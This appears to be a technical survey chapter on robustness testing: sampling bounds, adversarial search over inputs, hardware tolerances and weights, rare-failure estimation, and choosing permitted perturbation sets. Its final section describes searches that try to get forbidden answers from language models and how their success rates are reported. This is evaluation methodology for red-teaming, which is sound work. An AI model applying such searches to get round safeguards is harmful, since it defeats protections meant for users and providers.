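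Samuel Wilks described a related method in 1941. The tester chooses a probability and gets an error threshold from the draws, rather than choosing the threshold and bounding the probability of exceeding it. The chance that 59 draws all fall below the 95th percentile of the error is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the largest of them has a 95.2% chance of lying above it. With 58 draws the chance is 94.9%, just too low for 95% confidence. Covering the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 draws.

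Both methods work for any number of uncertain parameters and any shape of error distribution. They assume that the draws are independent and come from the distribution the system will meet. Clopper–Pearson also assumes that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. Neither method limits the size of the errors beyond the threshold. In the example above, the largest error in 59 draws would be 1% in 97 tests out of 100, which is correct for the 95th percentile but is a tenth of the worst-case error.

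### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

For classifiers with many inputs, a low failure rate under random noise is compatible with a very small robustness margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a flat decision boundary. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. The ℓ2 distance from the original input to the boundary is then:

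distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

As in randomised smoothing, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the input across it, and that part has a standard deviation of σ regardless of the input's dimension. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so it makes the noise vector longer without bringing the input closer to the boundary.

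With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Noise about 24 times as long as the robustness margin therefore causes an error only once in 100 tries. With three numbers per input, the typical length would be 0.17.

Weaker noise is even less informative. At a typical length of 2.3, still ten times the margin, the network misclassifies about one noisy copy in 67 million. A gradient search can easily find a misclassified input when the boundary is flat.

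Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

The formula can be badly wrong for a single image. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at the poodle class found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted search found a different wrong class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

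The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images therefore have an error within 0.23, and no search is needed to show this. To raise this limit to 0.5, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall below 3 in 10 million. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the original image, and gives only an upper limit on robustness. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance with PGD and found that five networks were already close to this limit.

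### A search over hardware tolerances

Random testing can also underestimate the worst-case error of hardware that has many slightly uncertain parts. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured this effect on simulated Fourier neural operators, networks that predict physical fields such as pressure and, in this case, compute partly with light. In each of four layers, a lens separates a signal into spatial frequencies, a programmable mask weights them, and a second lens recombines them.

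A manufactured device never matches its design exactly. The mask may sit a fraction of a pixel out of place, the lens may be slightly out of focus, and neighbouring mask pixels may blur into one another (crosstalk). The simulation has eight such parameters per layer, or 32 in all, each with its own tolerance. The mask, for example, may shift by up to 0.3 pixels in each direction. The permitted set is the 32-dimensional box of all combinations within tolerance, and each point represents one possible device. The network's inputs do not change.

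The team trained 120 models, covering four prediction tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each model they drew 1,000 devices uniformly from the box. They also searched the box with PGD, differential evolution, CMA-ES and two methods that try its corners. They selected each search's worst device using 64 test inputs, then measured that device's error on the remaining inputs. For the random devices, they took the maximum error directly from those remaining inputs, so the comparison slightly favoured random testing.

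In all 120 models, the device found by search had a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. The table compares it with the worst of the first 200 random devices.

| Task | Searched error ÷ worst of 200 random devices |
|---|---|
| Pressure in a porous material (Darcy flow) | 1.35–2.14 |
| Swirling flow (Navier–Stokes) | 1.29–2.03 |
| Flow in a cavity with a moving lid | 1.08–3.10 |
| Heat exchanger | 1.34–2.95 |

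The median ratio was 1.79. Against the worst of all 1,000 devices, the ratios ran from 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63.

Some of the cavity error has no physical meaning, because the pressure in a closed cavity is defined only up to a constant. Removing the average pressure from both the predicted and true fields lowered the highest ratio from 3.10 to 2.15, but all 30 ratios stayed above 1.

The main comparison also used one fixed set of random pixel errors in the masks. When the team redrew these errors 20 times and added detector noise, the average error of the searched device was still at least as large as that of the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of 120 models. The four exceptions were all cavity models, in which the pixel errors mattered about as much as the 32 parameters.

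No random device reached the error found by the search, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of drawing such a device is 0.37% for each model, or 0.78% if the bound is to hold for all 120 models at once. Large errors were rare among random devices. Five of the six training methods used devices from across the box, and they produced 100 models. In 97 of these, none of the 1,000 random devices had more than twice the error of a device built exactly to design, but the searched device did in 72 of the 100.

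### More draws do not close the gap

The search used 16,256 evaluations per model and the random test only 1,000, so Roy and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal budgets on 24 models. The table shows how much the error found by the search still exceeded the error of the worst device that each sampling method selected.

| Sampling method, 16,256 devices | Searched error ÷ sampled error |
|---|---|
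| Uniform random | 1.21–2.26 |
| Sobol' points, which cover the box more evenly | 1.19–2.16 |
| Random corners of the box | 1.00–1.90 |

On eight models, the error found at the corners came within 10% of the error found by the search. Checking corners requires no gradients, so it is a good first screen, but on four of the heat-exchanger models the search found errors 1.52 to 1.90 times as large as those at the corners.

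For one model per task, sampling was extended to 100,000 uniform draws. On the inputs used for the search, the worst draw reached only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search. The upper limit on the probability of drawing a device as bad as the one the search found fell to 0.0037%.

A simple model shows why extra draws help so little. Suppose the error depends linearly on 32 parameters, each of which runs from −1 to 1 and can add at most g to the error. The worst device has every parameter at its harmful limit, for an excess error of 32g. In a random device most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the excess is g√(32/3), or about 3.3g. The largest excess among N draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 draws that is about 12g, so the worst device's excess is 2.6 times as large. Even a billion draws would reach only about 21g.

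For models trained across the box, the observed ratios of excess error were between 2.0 and 5.4 at 1,000 draws. The linear model therefore correctly predicts the direction of the gap but not its size. It also predicts a smaller gap when there are fewer independent parameters. When the team forced all four layers to share the same eight values, the ratio to the worst of 200 random draws fell to between 1.07 and 1.44. On the porous-material and swirling-flow tasks, the ratio fell because random testing found worse devices, while the error found by search hardly changed.

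Statistical extrapolation from random tests also underestimated the worst case. The team fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 1% of the 100,000 errors. The fit predicted the largest error in a sample of that size to within 6%. But it put the highest possible error for the swirling-flow model at 21.6%, although the search had already found a device with 26.2%. For the cavity model, it gave 2.06%, while the search had found 2.54%. A fit can therefore predict the errors in random samples well and still miss the worst case. This is a further reason for caution with the CLEVER score, which also extrapolates from random samples.

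### Which searches won, and where they led

The best search depended on how the team had trained the model. For models trained across the box, PGD or differential evolution found the worst device in 96 of 100 cases. On three of the four tasks, a single 30-step PGD run starting near the centre of the box reached 97% to 100% of the highest error found, with far fewer evaluations than the random test. The run had to start slightly off centre because the gradient with respect to the mask's position is zero when the alignment is perfect. On the cavity task, no single method dominated.

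The other 20 models were trained with only random pixel errors, with all 32 parameters at their design values. For 13 of them, the worst case found came from a search that moves between corners of the box by switching one parameter at a time between its limits. Differential evolution and CMA-ES were still improving when their budgets ran out, so the true worst cases may be worse than those found.

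The worst devices were often not the most degraded. In the six models the team examined on three tasks, every layer of the device the search found had the lowest contrast the tolerances allowed, but also the least crosstalk and almost perfect alignment. The networks may have adapted to the blur present in training, although no experiment isolated this cause. Testing only the obviously bad end of each tolerance would miss such a device.

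Average errors were also a poor guide to choosing tolerances. Widening every tolerance from a quarter to twice its assumed size multiplied the error found by adversarial search by 2.6 to 8.1. The average error over random devices rose by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.75, so someone who looked at averages would conclude that loose tolerances have almost no effect on error.

### Training on searched devices

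One training method started with a model already trained on random devices and continued training it. On half of the batches, the method first used two PGD steps to find a harmful device. The table gives the average error over five seeds on the heat-exchanger task.

| Devices used in training | Built to design | Worst of 200 random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to design, with random pixel errors | 0.243% | 3.55% | 4.82% |
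| Random | 0.351% | 0.438% | 1.18% |
| Random, with longer training | 0.329% | 0.414% | 1.13% |
| Random, then random and searched | 0.327% | 0.406% | 0.952% |

The first method performs best on a perfect device, but its error under adversarial search is about 20 times as large. Training on random devices removes most of this weakness, and adding devices found by the search to the training reduces the error under search further.

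The mixture gave the lowest searched error of the six methods for every task and seed. Compared with longer training on random devices, it lowered that error by an average of 22% on the porous-material task, 13% on the swirling-flow task, 44% on the cavity and 16% on the heat exchanger. It also did best against the corner searches and CMA-ES, which were not used in training, so the improvement was not limited to PGD. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each batch with a searched device needed two extra forward and backward passes. The mixture also did not close the gap between searched and random devices, and on the heat exchanger its searched error was still more than twice the highest error among 200 random devices.

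### Passing the Wilks test and failing the search

Nuclear engineers often run a simulation code 59 times with random inputs and compare the largest result with a safety criterion. Roy and colleagues applied this test to the average pressure that their heat-exchanger models predict. For each of 39 models, nine of them with a more detailed simulation of the mask pixels, they searched for the device with the largest pressure error. In all 39 cases, the device they found had a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices.

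With an error threshold of 1% of the mean pressure, 11 models passed the Wilks test but failed under adversarial search. For these models, the largest error among the first 59 random devices was between 0.29% and 0.59%, and none of the 1,000 random devices exceeded 1%. The devices found by search had errors of 1.01% to 1.76%. The Wilks result was still correct, because the test concerns the 95th percentile of error, which was well below 1%. But random testing did not reveal that a device within tolerance could exceed the threshold.

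At a threshold of 5%, five other models passed the Wilks test but failed under search, which found errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. For these models, between one and eight of the 1,000 random devices exceeded 5%, so a longer random test would have given a warning. The number of such cases depends on the thresholds, which were illustrative.

The search has to maximise the quantity that matters to the engineer. In one model, the device with the largest error over the whole field had a pressure error less than half that of the worst random device. A search that maximised the pressure error instead found one 2.45 times the largest among the random devices.

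A certificate, meaning a proven upper bound on the error, would limit how far the true worst case could exceed the largest error found by search. The team computed such a bound for two porous-material models. When they shrank all tolerances to 0.5% of their assumed size, the bound was at most 1.09 times the largest error found. At 1% it was more than twice that error, and at full size it was at least 600 million times as large. For the full tolerances, the search therefore gives a lower limit on the worst-case error, but the bound is too loose to give a useful upper limit.

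All of these results come from simulation. The tolerances are representative values, not measurements of a product, and the optical model leaves out many real effects, such as drift and detector saturation. Uniform sampling is a convenient reference but does not describe how manufacturing errors arise, so the 0.37% limit does not predict what fraction of manufactured devices would fail. The comparison itself carries over best, because it held with other tolerances, two models of crosstalk and the more detailed mask.

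### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure a small probability. To estimate a failure probability of one in a billion to within about 10%, a tester has to see around 100 failures, which takes 100 billion draws. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. For a classifier, let the danger score be the score margin with its sign reversed, so that a failure is a danger score of zero or more. The method works as follows:

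1. It draws 10,000 random inputs from the permitted set and computes their danger scores.
2. It sets a threshold that the top 10% of the inputs reach, and discards the rest.
3. It copies the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies together the shares that survived each round.

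If 10% survive each of the first four rounds and 35% of the final population are failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.35, or 3.5 in 100,000. With 1,000 random steps per copy, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes nine rounds and fewer than 100 million passes through the network, about a thousandth of what plain sampling needs.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that, of 500 statements about this network, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, taking about three seconds per statement. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per statement and missed the eight rarest violations. They also ran the method on a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever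 failures were common enough to compare the two.

Splitting resembles an evolutionary search, but it copies and moves inputs by rules that let it estimate the probability of failure as well as find dangerous inputs. Like a search, it is conclusive only when it finds failures, and a nonzero estimate comes with actual examples of them. If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero, so the method stops once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and reports zero. A report of zero can therefore mean that no failure exists, that failures are rarer than the minimum, or that the random steps never reached an isolated region of them.

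Language models raise the same problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often small models with one to four layers would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) after reading random strings of tokens. They used about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of text to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

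Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output and then corrects for the bias. If an input that produces the output is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. In a comparison, both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation.

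Importance sampling must find inputs that trigger the output, so it fails wherever a search fails. Extrapolation, the weaker approach, can return an estimate without finding any such input, but the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a third method, multilevel splitting, and applies it to a model's internal values, partly because text is discrete and cannot be changed in small steps.

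Developers may also want to know how a model will behave over far more queries than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk from a larger set of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that the method requires access to the distribution of queries after deployment. It therefore forecasts the worst of many queries drawn from that distribution, the kind of prediction for which the Pareto fit was accurate in optical devices. It does not bound what a user could achieve by deliberately writing a query.

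### Which quantity should govern design

The argument for designing for the worst case is strongest when someone chooses the conditions. An attacker who can pick any permitted input will not pick one at random, so the share of harmful inputs hardly matters. Webb and colleagues accept that with an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are, and that their method may miss failures confined to a tiny part of the permitted set. Wu and Hilton add that inputs that are rare in training can become common when the conditions of use change.

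Roy and colleagues give a second argument that does not assume an adversary. Each manufactured device has parameters at one fixed point in the tolerance box, and its owner does not know which. Suppose one point in 1,000 gives an unacceptable error. If the parameters changed at random with every calculation, each device would fail about once in 1,000 calculations. Because the parameters are fixed, one device in 1,000 may instead fail every time while the others never fail. A tolerance specification meant to guarantee acceptable performance from every device within its limits must therefore account for the device that always fails.

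Webb and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is often unattainable, for example in a network that recognises objects in front of a car, and that some risk is acceptable in most applications. If two networks both have adversarial examples, a yes-or-no verdict on robustness cannot rank them, but a failure probability can. The robustness margin can also rank them, though it does not show how common the failures are.

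In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that training against the worst case is too conservative, because a few rare changes determine the solution and lower accuracy on unchanged inputs. Under their probabilistic alternative, an input counts as robust if the network misclassifies it under at most a share ρ of the permitted changes. In training, they minimise the average loss over the worst share ρ of random changes, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument against worst-case training.

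Their theory supports the claim about cost. For two classes that form Gaussian clouds, they prove that the price of this kind of robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, provided ρ is above zero. At ρ = 0, which is the worst case, the price does not vanish. The CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 show the benefit, and also what it leaves out:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images robust to 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
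|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training keeps almost all of the ordinary accuracy and does best against random changes, but PGD still finds an adversarial example within the same size limit for nearly every image.

The geometry of noise explains both results. In a ball of radius ε with 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the volume passes only about 0.04ε from the centre. Robustness to 99% of the changes therefore requires a margin of only about 4% of ε, which is why it reduces accuracy so little. Even if ρ were one in a billion, the required margin would be only about 11% of ε. Robey and colleagues find that lowering ρ improves accuracy under PGD but reduces ordinary accuracy, so a designer can choose a compromise. In high dimensions, however,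 a ρ that sounds strict may still protect only against very small deliberate changes.

One objection to using the worst case is that the result depends heavily on where the designer sets the limits. If measurements showed that the harmful combination of tolerances never occurs in manufacturing, protecting against it would waste accuracy or money. The designer could then remove that combination from the permitted set and search again. A failure probability depends on assumptions at least as much, because estimating it requires a whole distribution, and data are scarcest for the rare events that matter most.

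For optical hardware, Roy and colleagues recommend random testing to estimate how often devices exceed a limit, and a search to find how large the error can become. If the two methods give conflicting results, as they did for the 11 heat-exchanger models, the right response depends on the use. A manufacturer who can test each device before sale may accept a small failure probability and discard the devices that fail, but one who can't test them all has to tighten the tolerances, retrain the network or promise less accuracy.

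## Which changes should count

Every robustness margin, worst-case error and failure probability holds only for the permitted set used to measure it. Suppose two classifiers of small photographs have the same ℓ∞ robustness margin on every test image, but one of them misclassifies most images after a 10-degree rotation. A search with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 cannot reveal this difference, because the rotated images lie far outside its permitted set. Rotating a 32 × 32 image by 10 degrees moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by about 2.4 pixels, so where a dark shape meets a bright background, some pixels can change by nearly 255 brightness levels, about 30 times the limit.

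The two classifiers may be equally good for a camera in a rigid mount, but for a camera on a drone that tilts in the wind, the rotation result probably matters more than the ℓ∞ margin.

### Where the norm ball came from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* justified the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. This supports an ε of about 1/255. For handwritten digits, the paper used an ε of 0.25 for a different reason. Each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate moderate changes in a pixel's brightness, as people do.

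Neither argument leads to 8/255 for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues chose ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255, for CIFAR-10 without deriving it from a sensor or an attacker. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they called for more comprehensive measures of it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had used values of 16 and 32. RobustBench still uses 8/255, which is best understood as a convention.

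Researchers keep the convention largely because norm balls are convenient. A search that leaves an ℓ∞ ball can return to it by clipping each pixel, and a verifier can describe the ball with two linear inequalities per pixel. Nobody has to look at the images, and laboratories can compare their results.

### The objection from real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this convenience had cut the field off from real security problems. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm ball. Real attackers usually have more freedom, and the table lists the kinds that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish.

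| What the attacker may submit | Example | Is there an original to measure from? |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | They found no compelling case | Yes |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated stream of a boxing match | Yes, but large changes are acceptable |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | Audio that triggers a voice assistant | Not necessarily |
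| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, malware | Not necessarily |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | No |

Norms are a poor guide even to which changes people can notice. A sideways shift of one pixel is hard to see but large in any of the usual norms. Two pictures can also be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks obviously damaged.

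Researchers often motivate work on small changes by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind knocks signs over too, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a sign classifier is better if it resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Robey and colleagues' comparison showed this trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

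Defenders of norm balls reply that a network that fails such a simple test is unlikely to pass a harder one. A year before the critique, Mądry and colleagues had similarly called robustness against well-defined classes of attack a stepping stone towards full resistance.

The reply is strictly correct if the harder set contains the ball. For example, a network's robust accuracy under rotations combined with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 cannot exceed its accuracy under the ℓ∞ changes alone. But a set of rotations alone does not contain the ball, so a network could fail the ℓ∞ test and still handle every rotation it will meet. Passing the ℓ∞ test doesn't show that it handles rotations either. A norm ball is useful for comparing networks and searches, but an engineer needs a separate reason to think it describes operating conditions. Gilmer and colleagues criticized claims about security but accepted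 that there are other reasons to study small changes.

### When the correct answer changes

A search normally keeps the original label and counts any other prediction as an error. This is correct only if the true label stays the same throughout the permitted set. Suppose an object belongs to class A when a measurement x is below 1 and to class B when it is above 1. A perfect classifier switches at x = 1. For an object at x = 0.4, a search that keeps the label A gives a margin of 0.6, even though this classifier never makes a mistake. A classifier that switches at 1.2 is wrong between 1 and 1.2 but gets a larger margin of 0.8.

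In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens at 8/255, using their best CIFAR-10 network, which still headed the RobustBench ranking in 2026. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it got wrong without any change.

Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object of the original class.

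| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume perfect accuracy on the 7,371 images that the network got right, which the judges never saw. The judges also misclassified some of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, though far fewer than the altered versions, so some images may have been hard to read before they were altered. The study used three judges, all from the team that built the network, so it can show that the problem exists but cannot measure it precisely.

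The corrected score of 79.49% has a further weakness because the team screened only images that the network had got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise the score. For some of the 727, another search might find a different image within 8/255 that fools the network but not people. Robust accuracy would stay at 73.71% if the search found one for all 727, and would be 80.98% if none of them had a valid adversarial example. This range of about seven points is wider than the 2.6-point gap between first and fourth place on RobustBench, though invalid images may affect all the leading networks in a similar way.

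Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training. They take its agreement with the human figure as evidence that invalid images cause the limit. The explanation is plausible, but both numbers depend on strong assumptions.

Invalid images can make the measured margin too small, whereas a weak search makes it too large. For example, the nearest "error" may be an image that people also see as a frog. The distance a search finds is therefore an upper bound on the margin only if the original label still applies at that distance. Underestimating a margin can distort comparisons. Invalid images can also affect training. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the searches used in adversarial training produce such images, so the network learns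 to give them the wrong label.

The risk of producing invalid images grows with ε. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 4.5, but noted that changes of this size could confuse a person. When changes are larger than that, a high score may count against a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people inspect the adversarial examples and remove invalid ones from the benchmark. They also call for searches that produce only valid images.

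### Rotations, lighting and patches

A permitted set based on the system's use often has far fewer dimensions than a norm ball. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, so a tester can try every angle from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1 with 201 passes through the network. Adding 21 brightness levels makes 4,221 combinations. The margin is then in degrees or percent of brightness, and an engineer can compare the degrees directly with how far the camera tilts. A grid can still miss a failure between two of its points, so it does not give a certificate.

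Even ordinary lighting changes can fall outside the standard ball, which limits each pixel's change to 8 levels. Brightening a picture by 10% moves a pixel at level 200 by 20 levels. Changes outside the ball must also preserve the correct answer. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so the rotations used to test a digit reader must stop well short of 180 degrees.

Printed patches need a different set of allowed changes. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* explains that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image but may completely control one part, such as a sticker on an object or an advertisement on a web page. Within that part, they don't need to keep the change small. A 50 × 50 pixel patch covers only 5% of a 224 × 224 image but can change each pixel it covers by up to 255 levels.

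NVIDIA cautions that patches are brittle, because their success depends on placement, lighting and camera noise. The attacker chooses what to print but does not fully control how it appears in the camera's image. A realistic measure therefore combines a worst case with a probability, by finding the patch that causes errors in the largest share of viewing conditions and reporting that share. A search that optimises the patch for one fixed picture would greatly exaggerate the danger if the patch stopped working when the camera moved.

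For sensor faults, the natural limits are the number of faulty sensors and the range of values each can report. As with the heat-exchanger networks of Roy and colleagues, the tester also has to decide whether an altered reading represents a broken sensor or a real change in conditions.

### Changing only the phase

Radar and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce complex numbers. Each has a magnitude, the strength of the signal, and a phase, an angle that gives the signal's position in the wave's cycle. People usually look only at a picture of the magnitudes, so they can easily overlook a change in phase. In *Perturbing the Phase*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) therefore built a search that changes only the phase.

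Their permitted set also limits how far each complex number may move, to a distance of ε. Keeping the magnitude |x| fixed means moving around a circle of radius |x|, so the largest permitted change of phase is:

2 arcsin(ε / (2|x|))

With ε = 0.01, the phase of a value of magnitude 1 can change by at most 0.57 degrees, while that of a value of magnitude 0.01 can change by up to 60 degrees. At a magnitude of 0.005 or less, any phase is allowed. The set therefore allows the largest phase changes in the weakest parts of the signal, where noise already makes the phase hard to interpret.

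Eilers and colleagues tested networks on radar images and prostate MRI scans. On the radar data, the multi-step phase-only searches reduced the networks' scores to zero at ε = 0.01 and above. Searches that could change both phase and magnitude did not do so at any ε tested.

This result cannot reflect the true worst cases, because every phase-only change also belongs to the larger set. The searches in the larger set must have missed errors that the phase-only searches found. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a network appears more robust against an attacker with more freedom. Eilers and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes the optimisation easier. A tester can therefore run the phase-only search as well and count its successes towards the larger set.

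The same finding weakens another of their results, that complex-valued networks are often more robust than networks that use only real numbers, because that comparison relies on the less effective searches. Stronger searches might change which networks appear more robust.

### Errors in the weights

Disturbances can also alter the network itself. Compute-in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of one or more memory devices and multiply by passing currents through them. This saves energy, but programming a device never gives exactly the intended conductance. The manufacturer can limit the error with write-verify, which programs the device, reads it back, and corrects it until it is within tolerance.

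Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, assumed that write-verify keeps every weight within 0.03 of its intended value. The permitted changes form an ℓ∞ ball around the weights instead of the input. Yan, Hu and Shi looked for the single set of weight errors that does the most harm over the whole test set, whereas a search on inputs can choose a new change for each image. They used gradient descent on a weighted sum of two terms, one for the network's accuracy and one for the largest weight error.

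The table compares the lowest accuracy in 100,000 random draws with the results of their search and of an existing version of PGD for weights.

| Network and dataset | No weight errors | Worst random draw | PGD on weights | Search by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
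| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the random draws took 90 hours and the search took 20 minutes. The altered LeNet labelled most digits as 1, and its average confidence was 0.90 on its wrong answers but only 0.47 on its right ones. A monitor that accepts high-confidence outputs would therefore miss many of these failures.

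The available remedies helped only partly. Keeping the worst-case accuracy loss within five points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 required a tolerance of 0.005 instead of 0.03, which would make programming very slow. Training against harmful weight errors raised LeNet's worst-case accuracy to 98.26% at the original tolerance, but ResNet-18 reached only 34.84% on CIFAR-10 and 7.41% on Tiny ImageNet.

Whether such a worst case should count depends on what could cause it. Yan and colleagues treat the errors in different devices as independent. If ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights contributed equally to a linear loss, with errors spread uniformly within the tolerance, the worst combination would lie more than 5,000 standard deviations from the average. The worst of 100,000 random draws would typically lie about 4.4 away. Under the same assumptions, the worst case for the optical devices with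 32 parameters would lie about ten standard deviations away. In practice, independent errors would never produce the worst ResNet-18 chip. But a shared cause could push many weights in a harmful direction together, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturing defects are correlated across a chip.

One research group argued that safety-critical uses must consider the worst case, however unlikely, and suggested testing the accuracy of every programmed chip instead of a sample. In later work from the same group, *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that the worst configurations may be too rare to serve as a design target. They propose using a low percentile of accuracy instead, such as the value that only the worst 1% of chips fall below.

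For independent errors, the percentile is the better design target, and a Wilks test on random chips can give a lower bound on it. A percentile is also more informative than the still-common average. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025), for example, reports average accuracy over 200 random draws. If the errors share a cause, such as a common drift in all the conductances, the tester can search a smaller set that describes that cause.

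### Why text has no natural distance

"The valve is now open" and "The valve is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase of either sentence can keep its meaning with few of the same words. The number of changed letters or words therefore doesn't reliably show whether the correct answer has changed. Distances between a model's internal representations of two texts don't solve the problem, because each model has its own representations and so its own unit of distance.

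Often there is also no original text to measure a change from. Gilmer and colleagues note that a spammer can compose a message from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a language model can likewise usually send any text, so the size of a change means little in such a test. If a model accepts pictures as well as text, a tester can still measure a margin for the picture while keeping the text fixed.

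Researchers who run searches on language models therefore usually report the success rate within a given number of queries. Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden requests, and a search gets a forbidden answer for 20 of them within ten queries each and for 60 within 1,000. Plotting these rates against the number of queries allowed gives something like a robustness curve, but the horizontal axis shows search effort instead of the size of a disturbance. A more efficient search would raise the curve even if the model stayed the same.

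Each forbidden answer proves that a harmful input exists for that request, so 60% is a lower bound on the share of requests that have one. The budget matters in practice only if real users face a similar limit, for example because the provider blocks an account after repeated attempts. To compare two models by how often the search succeeds, a tester has to use the same requests, the same budget, equally strong searches and the same rule for deciding which answers count as forbidden.

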